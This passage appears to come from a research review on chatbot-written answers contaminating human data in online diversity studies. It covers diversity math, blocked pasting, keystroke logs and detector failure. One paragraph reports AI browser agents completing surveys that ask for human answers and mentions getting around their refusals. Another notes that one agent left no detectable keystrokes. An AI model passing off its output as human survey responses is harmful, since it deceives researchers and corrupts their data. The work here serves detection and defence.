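The effective number of human answers falls from 20 to about 7. If the model under study also has a collision probability of 0.50, its effective number is 2. By this measure, people are really ten times as varied as the model but appear only 3.4 times as varied. The human-relative ratio from Azad and Baten changes much less, from 0.53 to 0.59, so a researcher who reports only that ratio could miss the problem.

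Contamination can also make people look *more* varied. This happens at low levels of contamination when a human answer matches a model-written one less often than it matches another human answer, so that κ(HM) is below κ(H). For example, let κ(H) be 0.2, κ(HM) be 0 and κ(M) be 0.5, with 10% of the answers model-written:

0.81 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.167

The effective number rises from 5 to 6. At this level of contamination, only 1% of pairs consist of two model-written answers, whereas 18% are mixed, so the mixed pairs decide the direction of the error. As contamination increases, the repetition among the model-written answers takes over:

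| Share of model-written answers | Effective number, first example | Effective number, second example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 |
| 10% | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.0 |

In the second example, people still look more varied than they are until the model-written share reaches 57%.

The second case can happen in practice. When asked for a country, 66% of the students in Parikh's norms named the United States, which the models almost never did. If one student in ten had pasted in a chatbot's answer, the share naming the United States would have fallen to about 59%, and the chance of two people both naming it would have fallen from 44% to 35%.

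In another example, Xu and Malkin asked survey participants whom they would like to have dinner with and sorted the answers into 11 categories. Among the 46 flagged participants, 16 chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the 153 unflagged participants. Unflagged participants more often chose someone they knew (40%, compared with 28% of flagged participants) or a performer (19%, compared with 2%). Two unflagged answers fall in the same one of these three categories about 20% of the time, while an unflagged and a flagged answer do so about 12% of the time. Unflagged answers would still match each other more often than they match flagged ones, however the remaining answers are split among the other eight categories. A few pasted answers would therefore have made the unflagged group look more varied.

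Correcting for contamination is possible in principle. If we know the other terms, we can solve the formula for κ(H):

κ(H) = [κ(observed) − 2c(1 − c)κ(HM) − c²κ(M)] / (1 − c)²

The result depends heavily on the contamination rate c. In the first example, the correct c of 40% recovers the true effective number of 20. With 33%, the low end of the first Mechanical Turk estimate, the corrected number is only 9.5. With 46%, the high end, κ(H) is negative, which is impossible. Researchers would need to know c much more precisely than any of these studies could measure it.

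### Requests and blocked pasting

The best test of prevention is the second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, which assigned 720 Prolific workers at random to nine versions of the summarising task. The versions combined three forms of request with three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot. The table shows their estimates of model use from the classifier:

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting blocked |
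|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimate by a little over 40%. The gentler request had almost no effect on its own. Each cell has only about 80 people, so small differences between cells may be due to chance.

The direct request probably reduced admissions of ChatGPT use more than it reduced the use itself. Among workers who faced no obstacle, it lowered the share who said they had used ChatGPT from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The researchers' most reliable signs of use, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, identified 31 workers, of whom only 11 admitted using it.

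These safeguards are also part of the elicitation condition, so they could change the answers people write themselves. Among summaries the classifier labelled as human, the direct request reduced essential information but did not significantly affect how similar the summaries were. This is mildly reassuring for diversity research, although people have less freedom in a summary than in a story.

Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, and flagged none of them for AI use. They flagged four of another 50 who were not asked to promise, but this difference is too small to rule out chance.

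They blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, and at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 84%, which relied mainly on records of pasting. About 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Blocking pasting can therefore replace the baseline error from model-written answers with error from useless ones. Unrelated answers would mostly form groups of their own and inflate the human spread, while repeated answers of "yes" would reduce it.

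Asking for human answers may work better on AI systems than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three browser agents, AI systems that operate a web browser for a user, on the surveys. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed the survey asking for human answers seven times, although it always declined to promise that it wouldn't use AI. A determined user could write instructions to get around these refusals, so the request will mostly stop casual use.

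### Keystroke records

Keystroke records are the strongest evidence available for typical online studies, because they show how an answer was entered, regardless of its content. A single paste doesn't prove that a participant used a model, since some people paste a phrase from the question or write in another program. In a Prolific pilot that *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) uses as an illustration, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin's combined rules are more selective. About 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the rules or admitted using a model.

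Records of typing and pasting don't catch people who read a chatbot's answer and type it out, which is easy when the answer is one word. AI agents can also be hard to catch this way. Perplexity's agent left traces of pasting, but Claude's produced no keyboard events. The lack of keyboard events was suspicious, though future agents may imitate typing more closely.

Prolific reports in *Authenticity checks* that its own tool, which combines more than 15 behaviours such as pasting and switching tabs, wrongly flags 0.6% of honest participants.

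Ordinary quality checks don't reliably identify participants who use language models. In the keystroke study on Prolific, participants flagged for model use did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so removing weak answers would have kept them. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of flagged participants answered a reading question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they used a model only for the written answers. These flagged participants also typically took longer than the others, although in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, nearly two thirds of the researchers who had noticed model use treated unusually fast answers as a sign of it.

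### Why detectors fail on short answers

Many detectors measure how probable each word is under a language model, because model-written text tends to contain more probable words. One word is weak evidence, so a detector has to combine evidence from many. Suppose, as a simplification, that words are independent and that each separates model-written from human text by 0.2 standard deviations. The chance that a model-written answer gets a more suspicious score than a human one would then be 92% for answers of 100 words, 67% for ten words and 56% for one word, compared with 50% for guessing.

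A chatbot's one-word answer is usually one that many people would also give. In the One-Word Census, the share answering "oak" was 31% for people and 95% for models. At those rates, if 10% of a sample's answers came from chatbots, every 100 answers would include 9.5 "oak" answers from chatbots and 27.9 from people. About three in four "oak" answers would therefore come from people, even though "oak" is the answer most typical of a model.

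Detectors are also unreliable on somewhat longer answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on three surveys that people had completed before 2020. They added answers that models had written from the question alone, human answers that models had polished, and complete surveys by AI agents imitating particular respondents. The best detector for each survey ranked a fully model-written set of answers as more suspicious than a human set 81% to 93% of the time. For the agents' surveys, most scores on this measure were between 50% and 65%.

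Wang and colleagues did better by looking at each respondent's whole set of answers. Agents answered more optional questions than people did, and their answers varied less in length. Four such cues raised the average score for the agents' surveys from 61% to 75%. But when set to wrongly flag 5% of people, the method caught only 28% of the agents. It also needs several written answers from each person, and many diversity studies collect only one.

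Using a chatbot to detect AI-written answers can be much worse. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) gave GPT-4 survey answers averaging about 30 words, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. GPT-4 labelled 42% of them as AI-generated. The older GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 6%.

### Why deleting model-like answers inflates human diversity

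Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers, 25 excluded them. Fourteen counted high similarity between workers' answers as a warning sign, and 13 counted close resemblance to known model output. Both are reasonable grounds for suspicion in most studies, but deleting human answers for either reason is a serious problem in a study of diversity, because the remaining answers will look more varied and less like the model's.

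The invented tree list from the start shows the effect. Sixteen of the fifty people named an oak. Suppose that ten more participants paste in "oak" from a chatbot, and the researcher then deletes every "oak" as suspicious:

| Sample | Answers | Effective number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty people | 50 | 6.4 |
| With ten pasted answers | 60 | 4.5 |
| After deleting every "oak" | 34 | 7.9 |

The deletion removes all the contamination, but it also removes 16 genuine answers, and the human diversity score ends up too high. In this example, the scores before and after deletion lie on either side of the true value, so reporting both would be more informative than choosing one. The two scores won't always lie on either side of the true value, because contamination can also raise the score.

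Zhang, Katoh and Pei measured how often a filter like this removes genuine answers. They generated 20 reference answers to each question with four models, and flagged any survey answer whose embedding was too similar to one of them. The table gives the range for two ways of prompting the models:

| Similarity threshold | Flagged, before ChatGPT | Flagged, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.0–17.9% | 9.7–11.9% |
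| 0.8 | 1.6–4.2% | 5.5–6.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.2–0.5% | 2.1–3.3% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the filter flagged a smaller share of answers after ChatGPT's release than before it, so the flags are weak evidence of who used a model. At 0.9, it rarely flagged a genuine answer, but if about a third of the answers were model-written, it would miss most of them. No threshold avoids the bias completely, because any genuine answers the filter removes are those most like a model's.

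This problem would have been especially serious for the abandoned pilot, because the *Artificial Hivemind* dispute is partly about whether people compare time to a river as often as models do. Deleting river metaphors because they sound like a chatbot's would have meant assuming the answer, so discarding the pilot was safer than trying to clean it up.

The same bias affects comparisons between suspicious and genuine answers. Veselovsky and colleagues found an average similarity of 45.6% among summaries labelled as model-written and 27.1% among those labelled as human. The classifier had learned to recognise ChatGPT's typical summaries, so it would tend to group similar texts together. Xu and Malkin grouped participants by behaviour instead and still found that flagged answers were more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for the rest. Their result has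 a different weakness, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 from Prolific.

For a diversity baseline, researchers should therefore exclude participants based on how they entered their answers, not on what the answers say. They should set the exclusion rules before reading the answers and report the results with and without the excluded participants.

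### Supervised sessions and older answers

Researchers can watch people answer in a laboratory, record their screens or use the locked browsers that some universities require for exams. Supervision should prevent most pasting, but none of these studies measured how much it reduces model use. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 students but told some of them to use a model, so the pilot doesn't measure how many would have used one unprompted. Supervised sessions cost more and usually draw from a narrower group of people, who may give more conventional answers when someone is watching.

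Answers collected before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022 are the safest, because contamination is close to zero on any platform and no filter is needed. These include the category norms and older story collections, but their prompt wording and respondents may not match those of a new study. A researcher could check for contamination by repeating an old prompt on a new sample. If the new answers are much less varied, contamination is one possible reason, along with changes in the respondents and in what people think about. This check misses contamination that leaves the spread unchanged or raises it.

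### People who edit with models or write like them

Some people use a chatbot only to polish an answer. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls this partial mediation and distinguishes it from full delegation, where the AI does the whole task. Whether a polished answer contaminates the baseline depends partly on the grouping rule. If someone thinks of a sandwich as a metaphor for time and a chatbot tidies the sentence, the idea is still human, and a count of ideas should include it. A measure of wording or style, however, would reflect the chatbot's habits. Keystroke records can't separate polishing from full delegation because both end with a paste, so researchers could ask people for their rough notes or first draft.

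Other people may write more like a chatbot because they have read a lot of chatbot output. Xu and Malkin cite research that found people using words typical of chatbots, such as "delve", more often than before. An answer that contains such words but was written unaided is still a human answer and belongs in a baseline of how people write today. Text-based detectors may wrongly flag it, but keystroke records would show ordinary typing.

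If reading model text has already made people write more alike, a carefully supervised sample from 2026 will include that change, and comparing model output with it will understate how much chatbots have reduced variety in total. Only older answers can show how people wrote before chatbots. But today's unaided writers are the right comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a story or write their own.
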